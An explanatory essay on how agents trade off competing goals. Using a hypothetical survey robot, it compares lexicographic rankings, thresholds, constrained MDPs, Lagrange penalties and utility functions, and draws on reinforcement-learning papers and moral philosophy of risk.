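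Gábor and colleagues have the donkey secure a critical amount of food first and then minimize thefts. They point out that a lower-priority goal matters only when several policies tie for best on the main one. They create such ties by counting food only up to the critical amount. All policies that feed the donkey enough then score equally on food, and the one with the fewest stolen plates is preferred.

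*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) gives the general definition. Each goal i except the last has a threshold τᵢ. The agent caps its score uᵢ on that goal at the threshold, giving min(uᵢ, τᵢ), and then compares the results lexicographically. The last goal has no threshold because more of it is always better.

The survey robot's safety score is minus the danger, because higher scores have to be better. The earlier limit of 0.01 per trip therefore becomes a threshold of −0.01. The rule lowers the scores of Stay, Detour and Scrub to −0.01. Edge already scores −0.01, and Crossing stays at −0.05. The robot then chooses among the four tied routes by number of cells, so it takes Edge on every trip, whether it has 1,000 trips left or none.

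Some designers instead use a *slack*, the amount by which the agent may fall short of the best available score. Tercan and Prabhu compare a threshold, "I need to get there in 30 minutes", with a slack, accepting a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest possible. For the survey robot, a slack of 0.01 also selects Edge, because the safest route has no danger. But if a dust storm added 0.02 to the danger of every route, including Stay, no route would meet the threshold, and the robot would fall back on the safest one, Stay. With the slack, it would still take Edge, which is only 0.01 worse than Stay.

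Thresholds are hard for learning programs to handle because most assume that the best action depends only on the present situation. Suppose the survey robot must first map 20 cells and then keep danger as low as possible, with two trips left. If it has already mapped 20 cells, it should stay at its base. If it has mapped 13, it should take Detour twice, and if it has mapped only 1, it must take Crossing twice. A program that records only the number of trips left can't tell these cases apart. It would also have to record how many cells it has mapped, which gives it many more situations to learn about.

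Tercan and Prabhu found that threshold-based learning methods do badly in most cases for this kind of reason, and sometimes never reach their intended destination. Their method adjusts the policy directly. At each step it improves performance on the most important goal that is still below its threshold, while limiting damage to the goals ranked above it.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) avoid the problem in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* by keeping to a strict ranking. One of their programs estimates every action's long-run score on every goal. It discards the actions that fall short of the best score on the first goal by more than a small tolerance, repeats this with the second goal and the remaining actions, and so on. They proved that the program finds the lexicographically best policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance is smaller than the smallest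 difference between any two actions' scores. A designer usually can't know that difference beforehand. Stay and Detour differ in danger by only 0.001, so with a tolerance of 0.002 the survey robot would take Detour every time instead of staying at its base.

Skalse and colleagues tested their programs in a large grid world with a goal region and unsafe squares, where the agent slipped in a random direction on one step in ten. The program that chose actions by this filtering was the safest, but it earned no reward. Two other programs used the same ranking with a different learning method. They were less safe, about as safe as two of the standard methods for learning under constraints, but earned more reward than either of those methods. Programs with the same ranking therefore behaved very differently depending on how they learned.

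In another test, a simulated car had to cross a busy intersection, with avoiding collisions ranked above reaching its destination. All the programs collided about as often as one that drove at random, but they still got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, though it may not be acceptable to a user whose first priority is avoiding collisions.

### A limit on total danger

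Even with a limit of 0.01 per trip, a robot that takes Edge 100 times has a 63% chance of being lost. Owners who care about the whole mission can instead limit its total danger. The standard model for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent's situations, its actions, the probability of each result and the rewards. It assumes that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action. The constrained version adds a second quantity, here danger, and a limit on its expected total. The solution is a whole policy, because whether one trip is acceptable depends on how much danger the other trips will add.

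If losing the robot has a cost of 1, the expected total cost is the probability of losing it. Suppose the owners accept a 20% chance of loss over 100 trips. Taking Detour every time has only a 9.5% risk, so the robot can make some riskier trips. Switching a trip from Detour to Edge gains the most cells for the added risk. After 13 switches, the robot's chance of surviving all 100 trips is 0.999^87 × 0.99^13, or 80.4%. A fourteenth would lower it to 79.7%, below the 80% minimum.

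The robot should take its 13 Edge trips last. The order doesn't affect its chance of surviving all 100 trips, but an early accident prevents more mapping than a late one. The robot maps 412 cells on average with the Edge trips last, compared with 378 with them first.

The small part of the allowance still unused is just enough to change one Detour to Scrub, which was never the best route before. The robot can do slightly better by choosing at random on that trip, taking Edge with a probability of 60%. This uses the whole allowance and gains 1.8 cells on average, compared with 1 for Scrub. Random choices like this can be part of the best policy when a limit falls between two fixed plans.

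The robot also has to stick to its plan. If it survived the 87 Detours and then applied the 20% limit afresh to the last 13 trips, the limit would let it change two of the Edge trips to Crossing. Its chance of being lost, measured from the start of the mission, would then be 26%, because the risk it took on the Detours still counts towards the total.

A ranking of several limits turns into a series of these problems. Tercan and Prabhu describe the simplest method, which checks whether the agent can meet the most important limit, then adds the others in order until it can't meet them all together. The agent then keeps as many as it can, in order of importance. Skalse and colleagues note that a strict ranking has an advantage over any limit, because designers can use it to require the safest possible policy without knowing in advance how safe that is.

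### From a limit to an exchange rate

To solve a problem with a limit, mathematicians often replace the limit with a price. For the survey robot, instead of maximising cells subject to a loss probability of at most 0.2, they maximise

expected cells − λ × (probability of loss − 0.2)

The penalty λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, is the number of cells to subtract for losing the robot, and it can't be negative. It goes up if the best plan at the current penalty breaks the limit, and comes down if that plan is safer than it needs to be. Skalse and colleagues use this method in some of their learning programs, changing the penalty after each round in proportion to how far the policy is from the limit. Between changes, the program just maximises a weighted sum.

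Dynamic programming finds the survey robot's best plan for any fixed penalty for losing the robot. This penalty serves as V(0), the value of a robot that survives the mission.

| Price of losing the robot, in cells | Best plan for 100 trips | Expected cells | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 Detour, then 53 Edge, then 10 Crossing | 469 | 66% |
| 200 | 69 Detour, then 31 Edge | 442 | 32% |
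| 283 | 87 Detour, then 13 Edge | 412 | 20% |
| 300 | 91 Detour, then 9 Edge | 403 | 17% |
| 334 to 3,999 | 100 Detour | 381 | 10% |
| More than 4,000 | 100 Stay | 0 | 0% |

Owners who set a 20% limit therefore act as if the surviving robot were worth about 283 cells, even if they never think about its value. A small change to the limit can change this implied value enormously. A 10% limit allows the robot to take Detour on every trip and corresponds to a value of about 334 cells. A 9% limit forces it to stay at its base for 6 trips out of 100, which it would choose to do only at a value of 4,000 cells, twelve times as high.

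### The case for rules

Fixed priorities can fail badly in situations their designers did not foresee, but they have advantages. The first is that nobody has to state an exchange rate between goals. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers usually combine several goals in one reward. They guess some rewards and penalties, watch what the agent does, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. The effects are hard to predict. Doubling the reward for a power station's output, for example, may not double the output. The method also leaves engineers to decide what matters, when that decision belongs to the people who have to live with the result.

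People can set a limit on danger or journey time themselves, because it is in units they understand. The table of exchange rates weakens this argument, because a limit on total danger implies an exchange rate between danger and cells. I still expect owners to choose a sensible chance of losing the robot more easily than a sensible exchange rate, but they should check the rate that a limit implies before they settle on it.

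Rules also take little computation. Brooks built the robot's control system from small modules that each needed no more than 16 internal states, and suggested that many of them could fit on one chip. Colledanchise and Ögren warn that checking every condition repeatedly can take a lot of computation, for example when a condition needs slow processing of sensor data. A limit on total danger takes much more work to set up, because someone has to solve for the whole policy. After that, the survey robot needs only one comparison. It takes Edge if 12 or fewer trips follow, and Detour otherwise.

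People can read rules and check them. Colledanchise and Ögren report that the developers of a self-driving truck at the manufacturer Scania chose behaviour trees partly for this reason. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the problem with using a single overall score through the example of a robot that destroys a vase. If the robot has learned only that score, the only explanation it can give is that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate scores, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then see whether the robot had overestimated the risk to the dog or given it too much weight. The example supports keeping the scores separate, which a utility function can also do if it records them before adding them up.

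I find the most convincing advantage of rules to be that a large score on one goal can't override a rule about another. Suppose a faulty sensor reports that a route with a danger of 0.9 has 500 new cells. A robot that maximises a weighted sum, new cells minus 200 times the danger, gives the route 500 − 180 = 320 points and sets off. A robot with a danger limit of 0.01 per trip rejects the route however many cells the sensor reports. The limit doesn't protect against underestimates of the danger itself, so the route would pass if a sensor wrongly reported a danger of 0.009.

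Designers can also lose this protection by accident. If they solve for a 20% limit but install only the resulting danger penalty of 283 cells, the robot goes back to maximising a weighted sum. It would then take the faulty route on its last trip, because that route would score about 245 points and Edge about 4. To keep the protection, the robot has to check each route against the danger its plan still allows.

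## Why fixed priority rules fail in unforeseen situations

A danger limit protects the survey robot from an inflated cell count only while the limit suits the situation. Designers set a ranking or a limit by imagining situations and deciding what the robot should do in each. The robot receives only their decisions, so it can't detect when the reasons behind them no longer apply.

One rule sends the robot along Detour when hikers are on the path along Edge. Its designers judged a possible injury to be worse than losing the three cells the robot gives up by avoiding Edge. If a flood then raises the danger of Detour from 0.001 to 0.5 while the hikers are still on the path, the robot follows the rule and drives into the flood, although it could have waited at its base without hurting anyone. The designers would have wanted it to wait, but they gave it only the rule, without an estimate of how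 bad an injury or the loss of the robot would be.

Designers of utility functions can't foresee everything either. But if the function includes danger as a quantity, the flood lowers Detour's score even though nobody anticipated it. A fixed ranking responds to a change only when the change crosses a threshold the designers set in advance.

### Tiny probabilities

Suppose the designers test the robot on flat ground where every route is safe. They rank avoiding danger above exploring new cells. All the routes tie on danger, so the robot always takes the one with the most new cells, and the strict ranking looks like a good rule. Then a fault makes the sensor report a danger of at least 0.0001 for every move. Staying at the base is now the only option with no reported danger, so the robot stays there for good and never collects the evidence that would show the sensor was wrong.

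The ranking would be bad even if the sensor were right. With 999 trips to follow, the robot could lose about 9,500 cells, so a danger of 0.0001 means a loss of slightly less than one cell on average. The robot gives up 10 cells to avoid that.

Moral philosophers have the same difficulty with absolute prohibitions. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) points out that almost any action has some chance of breaking almost any rule. If breaking a promise is always wrong, and no risk of breaking one is acceptable, then every action is wrong, because any action might break a promise the agent has forgotten.

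An infinite penalty for losing the robot doesn't help, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so Detour and Crossing would come out equally bad. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor choosing among three drugs. All three cure a fatal disease but can also cause a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The third drug is obviously the best, but with an infinite penalty for death they all score minus infinity. A lexicographic order ranks the third drug first because it compares the probabilities of death directly. But it still requires accepting any loss on the lower goals for the smallest gain in safety, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes as implausibly fanatical.

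The best reply is to keep the ranking and ignore very small risks. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, defends strict priorities along these lines. If the survey robot treated any danger below 0.0002 as zero, the routes on the flat ground would tie again and it would go back to mapping. But small risks add up. If the danger of 0.0001 on each trip is real, a robot that ignores it for 10,000 trips has a 63% chance of being lost.

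Martin Smith says that ignoring small risks could, at worst, bring down the whole decision-theoretic framework. Smith proposes deciding which risks to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be, not by how improbable it is. On this view, the robot might ignore the chance of a meteorite on every trip, however many trips it made, but never the chance of slipping on Crossing, because slipping is normal there. The robot's designers, though, would have to list in advance what counts as abnormal, and such a list is likely to be wrong in unforeseen situations.

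### How risks are grouped

A threshold avoids paralysis because it permits some danger. But whether an action passes can depend on how the robot's plan is divided into actions. If the limit is 0.01 per action and each trip along Scrub has a danger of 0.006, two separate trips both pass. If a software update then lets the robot plan both trips as a single circuit, the circuit has a danger of about 0.012 and fails, although the robot would cover the same ground at the same total risk.

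Splitting actions has the opposite effect. Crossing has a danger of 0.05, well over the limit. If the crossing is split into six equally dangerous legs, each has a danger of about 0.0085, so a robot that plans one leg at a time will make the whole crossing without breaking its rule.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue against absolute moral rules using a case with two skiers. The skiers are on different paths down a mountain, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting its skier. Under your moral theory, you should kill deliberate attackers in defence of others but must never kill someone who threatens them innocently, and you aren't sure which kind of threat each skier is. Suppose the theory allows you to shoot when the chance of innocence is below 10%, and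 each skier independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. Considering each skier separately, you should shoot. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so you may not shoot both.

Huemer extends the argument to every theory that gives one consideration strict priority over another. It has six premises:

1. Some rule has strict priority. If an agent is certain that an action would break it, no amount of any lesser good can justify the action.
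2. When an action has only a probability p of breaking the rule, the theory can forbid it whenever p is above zero, only when p is 1, or whenever p is above some threshold in between.
3. Forbidding every p above zero would rule out nearly everything.
4. Forbidding only certain violations would rule out nearly nothing, because hardly anything is certain.
5. With a threshold, there are pairs of actions that are each acceptable whether or not the agent does the other, but unacceptable together.
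6. No correct theory has that result.

It follows that no rule has strict priority. Huemer calls the sixth premise "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". It applies only when each action is acceptable whether or not the other is performed. A bomb technician might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. This is not a counterexample, because cutting the red wire is not acceptable if the technician also cuts the blue one.

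Rules that require something have the reverse problem. Suppose that producing an artistic masterpiece takes priority over any amount of help for the poor, as long as the chance of success is above a threshold. Two artists each need $10,000, and each has a chance just below the threshold. Under this rule, the money should go to the poor if the two gifts are considered separately, but to the artists if they are considered as one gift of $20,000, because the chance that at least one artist succeeds is above the threshold.

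An obvious reply is to deny the fifth premise by applying the threshold to the total risk from everything the agent does, so that the second shot is unacceptable if you have already fired the first. Huemer answers with a court system that convicts only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold. If the threshold is 10%, the chance of innocence must be below 0.01%. Even under this extremely strict standard, a million convictions just under the limit would include about 100 innocent people, so the rule would forbid the whole system. If the total covers only the risks that each person has taken, the standard of proof would depend on who is on the jury. A juror who had helped convict someone in an earlier doubtful case would need stronger evidence than one who had not.

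The reply works better for the survey robot than for courts. On a mission of 100 trips, the owners can set one limit for the total danger and the robot can plan how to use it, so splitting or merging trips makes no difference. But this requires the mission to have a known end. With a lifetime limit of 20%, a robot that always took Detour could make 223 trips and would then have to stay at home forever.

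Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, suggest applying the threshold to the risk that each individual faces instead. Each skier faces an 8% risk of wrongful death, so on this view you may shoot both. Huemer objects that this favours spreading harm around. For example, suppose a soldier can end a war in several ways, each of which saves far more lives than it takes. Shooting the enemy leader's brother carries a 10.1% chance of killing an innocent person. Destroying one of ten cities at random will certainly kill a million innocent people, but each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk beforehand. With a limit of 10% per person, the soldier has to destroy a city rather than shoot the brother.

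Counting risk by individual doesn't change the limit on danger to the robot, because the same robot makes both trips. It does create a smaller version of Huemer's problem when the danger is to hikers. A limit of 0.01 per hiker would rule out a route with a 0.011 chance of injuring a single person but allow a route with a 0.009 chance of injuring each of 100 people, which would injure 0.9 people on average.

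In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney defends thresholds against the further complaint that any particular number is arbitrary, since it is unclear why 0.1% should be acceptable and 0.2% not. Tarsney answers with *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads.

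Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint a house this afternoon, but you also have a ticket to a big game. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise ranks above any pleasure, and breaking one ranks below everything else. If the chance that you promised is at least 50%, painting dominates. It is always worth at least 5, it is at least as likely as the game to be worth 20 or more, and only painting can keep a promise. Below 50%, the game is more likely to be worth at least 20, so painting no longer dominates. The 50% threshold follows from the ranking, so nobody has to choose it.

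A 50% limit is far too lenient for serious harms. Tarsney concedes that a judge should not convict when the chance of innocence is 49%, and presents the result as a minimum that other principles could make stricter. For the survey robot, a limit of 50% per trip would allow every route in the table.

Tarsney handles the skiers by evaluating each choice separately, without adding up the risks. Jackson and Smith had anticipated this with the case of a marksman who can kill both skiers with one bullet. Shooting them both is then a single action with a 15% risk. Tarsney replies that this is still two choices, because the marksman could have spared either skier. But if the marksman can only shoot both or neither, there is just one choice, and the rule forbids it. Whether you may shoot both therefore depends on whether you could have shot only one. Tarsney accepts this as a real drawback. The same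 approach would let the survey robot make the dangerous crossing only if it could turn back after each leg.

Huemer's own solution is to give up strict priority. If a rule counts with weight W against an action that is certain to break it, it counts with weight p × W against an action that has probability p of breaking it. With a weight of 200 cells on losing the robot, the danger counts as 1.2 cells for each of two trips along Scrub and 2.4 for the combined circuit, so it hardly matters whether the trips are judged separately or together. Huemer adds that W can be large enough for a rule to give way only in extreme circumstances. His argument works against limits on single actions and against strict rankings, but not against a limit on the total danger of a finite mission.

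### Short sight

The table of routes gives Stay a danger of zero because the designers assumed the robot could recharge at its base. Suppose the base charger breaks. The only other charger is on the far side of Crossing, and the battery has enough charge for one more trip. Driving there carries a 5% chance of losing the robot. Staying carries no danger at this step or the next, but when the battery runs out, the robot shuts down for good.

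Two robots that follow their priority rules perfectly are both certain to be lost. One ranks danger first when choosing each action, so it will stay where it is. The other has a limit of 0.01 per trip, so it will take Edge, map its last 7 cells and run out of power.

Ranking whole futures instead of single actions solves this problem. The robot compares a 5% chance of loss if it goes to the charger with a 100% chance if it doesn't, so it goes. A limit on total danger would also work, even if no plan could meet it, as long as the rule then chose the safest plan available.

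Looking further ahead improves the robot's estimate of danger only if it can predict that it will run out of power and that nobody will come to recharge it, which the designers may have left out. Even with a better estimate, a strict ranking won't let the robot accept any extra danger for the sake of another goal. Once it reaches the charger, it will park there and never map another cell, because no other future is less dangerous.

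Comparing futures can also take a great deal of computation. If the robot chooses among five routes on each of 20 trips, there are 5^20 possible sequences, or about 95 trillion. Dynamic programming avoids checking them all when the robot only has to minimise its chance of being lost, but this shortcut does not work when a threshold applies to the whole mission.

### Lost compromises

Tyrrell's animal deals with its most urgent goal first, so it runs due south from the hazard and gets nothing to eat, even though west and east are also safe and have food.

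The rule fails partly because of how it measures safety. If more distance from the hazard is always better, the animal chooses south because it is a few steps farther away, and the other goals never affect the choice. A threshold fixes this by treating every place more than, say, 20 metres from the hazard as equally safe. South, east and west then tie, and the animal chooses between them based on its next goal.

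The repair still doesn't let the animal compromise among its remaining goals. Suppose it can get 10 units of food but no water in the west, 10 units of water but no food in the south, or 6 units of each in the east. It goes west if food ranks above water and south if water ranks above food, so it never chooses the compromise in the east.

A threshold of 6 on food would send the animal east, because west and east would then tie on food and the animal would choose by water. But the threshold has to suit the site. If another site offered 5 units of food and 9 of water in the east, the animal would again go west and get nothing to drink, because the east fell one unit short of the threshold. Thresholds can reproduce compromises that designers have anticipated, but they do not give the animal a general ability to compromise.

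### Deadlock and oscillation

In Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942), robots obey three ranked laws. They must not harm people or let them come to harm; they must obey orders unless this conflicts with the first law; and they must protect themselves unless this conflicts with either of the others. On Mercury, two engineers send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool, but there is a danger to the robot near it. Speedy is expensive, so its manufacturer has strengthened the third law, and the engineers gave the order casually, which weakens the second. The second and third laws balance at a certain distance from the pool, and Speedy circles the pool at that distance for hours, talking nonsense.

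The engineers try increasing the danger to drive Speedy home, but the robot only settles at a new distance from it. One of them finally walks out into the deadly heat to make the first law override everything else, and Speedy rescues him.

A strict ranking of the laws would have kept Speedy from getting stuck in "Runaround", though people often read the story as a warning about ranked rules. Obedience outranks self-protection, so the robot should have gone straight to the pool. It gets stuck because the laws work in practice as opposing forces whose strength depends on the circumstances. The story is therefore a better illustration of a badly balanced weighted controller than of a fixed ranking.

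Ranked rules with thresholds can still get stuck in much the same way. Suppose the survey robot has two rules for moving from cell to cell. If the danger of the next move is above 0.01, it backs off one cell; otherwise, it advances towards unmapped ground. Ahead is a band of loose rock three cells wide, which the robot's sensor can detect only from the cell beside it. The robot backs off, loses sight of the rock and advances again, repeating this at the edge until the battery runs out. If the dangers of these moves alternate between 0.008 and 0.012, 20 moves add up to an 18% chance of loss. Driving straight through the band, at 0.012 for each cell, would have carried a 3.6% chance.

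Two robots can also block each other. If both have "give way to other robots" as their highest-priority rule and they meet in a narrow passage, both will wait forever. The rule is sensible for each robot individually, and the designers may never have tested two together.

These failures are among the easiest to repair. A thermostat avoids constant switching by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one. The survey robot could likewise remember that it had backed off and wait until the danger fell below 0.005 before trying again. It would need another rule for rock that never becomes safer, such as choosing a different destination after three attempts. The two robots need only a rule that the one with the lower serial number goes first. But somebody has to notice the loop or deadlock before repairing it, and a robot that is out of radio contact may drain its whole battery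 the first time it gets stuck.

### Chance

In 2022, Vamplew and colleagues found that a standard kind of program that learns by trial and error often fails to find the best way to follow a threshold rule when the results of its actions are random. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues confirmed the finding and tried several repairs in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (2025).

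The programs were *value-based*: they estimate how much reward each action in each situation will eventually bring, then choose the action with the best estimate. With several goals, they keep a separate estimate for each goal. In the two-step task, called Space Traders, a trader flies from planet A to planet B with a shipment and then returns to A with the payment. For each flight, the program chooses one of three ways to travel. The indirect way always succeeds but is slow. The direct way succeeds 90% of the time. Teleporting takes no time but succeeds only 85% of the time. A failed flight ends the mission.

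The rule was to succeed in at least 88% of missions and, subject to that, to take as little time as possible. This table shows five of the nine possible plans and how many of 20 training runs ended with each. The learning rate, which sets how far each new result shifts the estimates, stayed constant in one set of runs and shrank gradually to zero in the other.

| Outward flight | Return flight | Missions that succeed | Average time | Runs, constant rate | Runs, shrinking rate |
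|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22.0 | 4 | 0 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 | 13 | 20 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct | Direct | 81% | 12.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Indirect | Teleport | 85% | 12.0 | 2 | 0 |

The best plan is to fly out directly and return indirectly. The program found it once in 20 runs with a constant learning rate and never with a shrinking one.

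From planet B, a direct flight home is faster than an indirect one and succeeds 90% of the time, which meets the limit of 88%, so the program learns always to return directly. Of the three remaining plans, only the one with a safe outward flight meets the limit for the whole mission. The program therefore takes the risk on the return flight, where it saves about 2 units of time, instead of on the outward flight, where it would save 6.5.

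To choose correctly at B, the program would have to count the missions that never got there. If it flies out directly, 10% of missions have already failed, so the return flight has to be safe. But a trader at B is in the same position whichever route it took. The program kept a record of its reward so far, but it is rewarded for success only at the end, so the record was always zero at B. The survey robot makes the same mistake if it survives 87 Detours and then starts its 20% limit over for the remaining trips.

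The two runs that ended with teleporting home did so for a different reason. That plan succeeds 85% of the time, so if the program overestimates its success by only three percentage points, the plan passes the limit and looks like the fastest acceptable one. With a threshold, a small error in an estimate can therefore make the program choose a plan that breaks the rule. With a weighted sum, the same error can cause only a small loss, because the program can confuse only options that are nearly equally good. Shrinking the learning rate removed most of these errors, but the program then settled on the same wrong plan every time.

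Ding and colleagues then tried three repairs, all with a shrinking learning rate:

- They gave the program a penalty of 1 for every failed flight and adjusted the limit to match. It now found the best plan in all 20 runs. But when they added a stop on the direct route out, so that the failure came one step later, it found the best plan in none.
- They had the program keep statistics on all missions, including those that never reached B. This also worked in all 20 runs. It failed in all 20 when they changed the times so that it became better to take the risk on the way home.
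- They made the program commit to a complete plan before setting off. It found the best plan in 59 of 60 runs across the original task and two variants.

The third repair is the learning program's version of ranking whole futures. The result supports that approach, but the repair required a list of every plan. Space Traders has only 3² = 9 plans, while a task with three actions and 20 situations has 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. Even in Space Traders, when the program committed to a plan but kept a constant learning rate, it found the best plan in only 14 of 20 runs on the original task.

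Researchers built Space Traders to expose this weakness, so the experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how often it would in practice. They also concern a limit on the average over many missions, which is a different problem from that of an owner who cares only about the result of each single mission. Ding and colleagues recommend more work on methods that adjust the whole policy directly, such as Tercan and Prabhu's, because these don't choose separately at each step. Chance is common in real tasks. Ding's earlier thesis, *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022), gives the example of a self-driving car, which has several goals and must cope with bad weather and other drivers' mistakes.

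### Exceptions, contexts and wider limits

The natural response to a failed rule is to add an exception, but each exception covers only a case that somebody has thought of. "Take Crossing if the battery is low and the only working charger is on the other side" would have saved the stranded robot. Such exceptions are easy to read and leave the other rules unchanged, but they can conflict with one another, and ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations to check. Designers can find many of the bad combinations by watching the agent fail and revising its rules, as Joanna Bryson did in debugging a simulated animal. This works well in simulation, where failures do little harm, but less well for a robot that could be destroyed the first time it fails.

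A more systematic repair is to use different rankings in different contexts, for instance mapping first when the battery is full and charging first when it is low. This fits the evidence from animals, which accept more danger when they are hungry. But context-dependent rankings handle gradual changes badly, because the ranking flips at some battery level, and a robot near that level may switch back and forth. Designers can reduce the jumps by adding contexts, but the more they add, the closer they come to writing out a utility function case by case.

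Loosening the limit is the simplest repair and often the worst. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 per trip would let the stranded robot reach the charger. But it would also allow Crossing on all its other trips, so the robot would always take Crossing and, over a long mission, map far less than it does with Edge. No single limit would work, because the original was too strict for one trip and about right, or even too loose, for most of the others. Designers can instead replace the sudden jump at the limit with a penalty that grows steadily steeper. Researchers have compared this approach with threshold rules in a simulated task involving breakable bottles.

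### When a fixed ranking is enough

Some fixed rankings avoid most of these problems. A rule about the agent's own commands is safer than a rule about their results. The survey robot can't be certain that a trip won't destroy it, but it can be practically certain that it hasn't ordered its motors to exceed a set speed. Huemer allows that the argument from risk might not apply to strict priority where agents can be sure whether an action breaks the rule, though he doubts this rescues any widely held moral theory. Machine designers have an advantage here because they can choose rules the machine can check.

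A fixed priority rule also works better when obeying it does little harm in any situation that could arise. A factory robot arm that stops whenever someone enters its cage loses a few minutes of work, and a stationary arm is safe. "Stop if in doubt" is therefore a good rule for the arm, however crude its sensor. The same rule would be terrible for an aircraft in flight, and it became terrible for the survey robot when the base charger broke.

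Finally, a ranking does no harm where the higher goal matters more than anything the lower goals could offer. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* applies such a ranking to severe environmental harms such as catastrophic climate change, where many people would accept it. Even there, the ranking needs a way to ignore negligible risks, or it will sacrifice everything else for the smallest reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

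## Utility-based arbitration: weighted sums and curved functions

A ranking shows which goal matters more but not how much more, and most failures of fixed priority rules come from that missing information. A utility function supplies it by giving every outcome a single number. It isn't obvious that this makes sense, since map cells, a robot's survival and a hiker's injury have no common unit.

### What licenses a single scale

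The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in the 1940s. They considered an agent that chooses among gambles with known probabilities, and assumed four things about its preferences:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, it prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
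- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B (or any other chance), provided the rest of the gamble is the same.

They proved that such an agent acts as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and always chose the gamble with the highest expected utility.

The proof also shows how to find the utilities. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. For one trip of the survey robot, the best outcome might be that it returns with 10 new cells, and the worst that an accident destroys it before it maps any. By continuity, returning with 4 cells is exactly as good as some gamble between those two outcomes. If the owners decide that this gamble has a 98% chance of the best outcome and a 2% chance of the worst, then returning with 4 cells has a utility of 0.98. Independence lets us replace every possible result of a route with its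 matching gamble, so each route is equivalent to a single overall chance of the best outcome, and a larger chance is better. If every cell counts the same, the owners' answer implies that the surviving robot is worth 290 cells, since returning with 4 cells is then worth 294, which is 98% of the 300 for returning with 10.

Priority rules break these conditions, because a strict ranking violates continuity and a danger limit violates independence. With a limit of 0.01 per trip, the robot prefers Detour to Crossing. But suppose bad weather has a 90% chance of cancelling the trip. The danger of planning Crossing is then only 0.005, which is within the limit, and the robot chooses Crossing because it maps more. If the weather turns out to be good, the danger is 0.05 again and the rule forbids the trip the robot has just planned.

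The theorem doesn't show that anyone's preferences meet the four conditions. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) argue in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* that there is no indisputable way to reduce human values to one function, because people hold each value for its own sake and lack consistent utility functions. Designers can make an artificial agent consistent, but the numbers in its utility function still have to come from people, who may not be consistent themselves.

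### When goals may simply be added

A single number for each outcome need not be a sum over goals, because the value of one goal may depend on how well the agent does on another. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) sets out a test, which works like this for food and water. Compare two coin tosses:

- Heads brings 10 units of food and 10 of water, and tails brings nothing.
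- Heads brings 10 units of food and no water, and tails brings 10 of water and no food.

Either way, the agent has an even chance of getting the food and an even chance of getting the water; only the pairing differs. A sum with one term for each goal can represent the agent's preferences if and only if the agent is indifferent here and in every similar comparison.

A zebra that needs both food and water to get through the day fails the test, since it survives half the time when it is equally likely to get both or neither, and never when it gets only one. The survey robot passes as long as it transmits its data while it works, because a cell on the map is worth the same whether or not the robot survives. If it has to carry its data home, it fails, because cells stored on a wrecked robot are worth nothing. Its designers then have to multiply the chance of survival by the number of cells on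 board instead of subtracting a penalty.

Under a weaker condition, the formula gains a product term: a × u(food) + b × u(water) + c × u(food) × u(water), where each u is the utility of one goal alone. A positive c makes each goal worth more when the other is well satisfied. Designers who use a plain sum assume that c is zero, often without checking.

### The weighted sum and the route it never picks

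The simplest sum makes each term proportional to its goal. For the survey robot, that is

score = cells − w × danger

where w is the cost of losing the robot, in cells. The right w depends on how much mapping the robot still has ahead of it, but any fixed value will do here. Danger has to enter in proportion because it is a probability, so doubling it doubles the expected loss. If anything in the formula should curve, it is the value of the cells.

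| Weight w | Crossing | Edge | Scrub | Detour | Stay | Best route for nearby weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 4.70 | 3.95 | 0 | Crossing, below 75 |
| 200 | 0 | 5.00 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 0 | Edge, from 75 to 333 |
| 1,000 | −40 | −3 | −1 | 3 | 0 | Detour, from 333 to 4,000 |
| 5,000 | −240 | −43 | −25 | −1 | 0 | Stay, above 4,000 |

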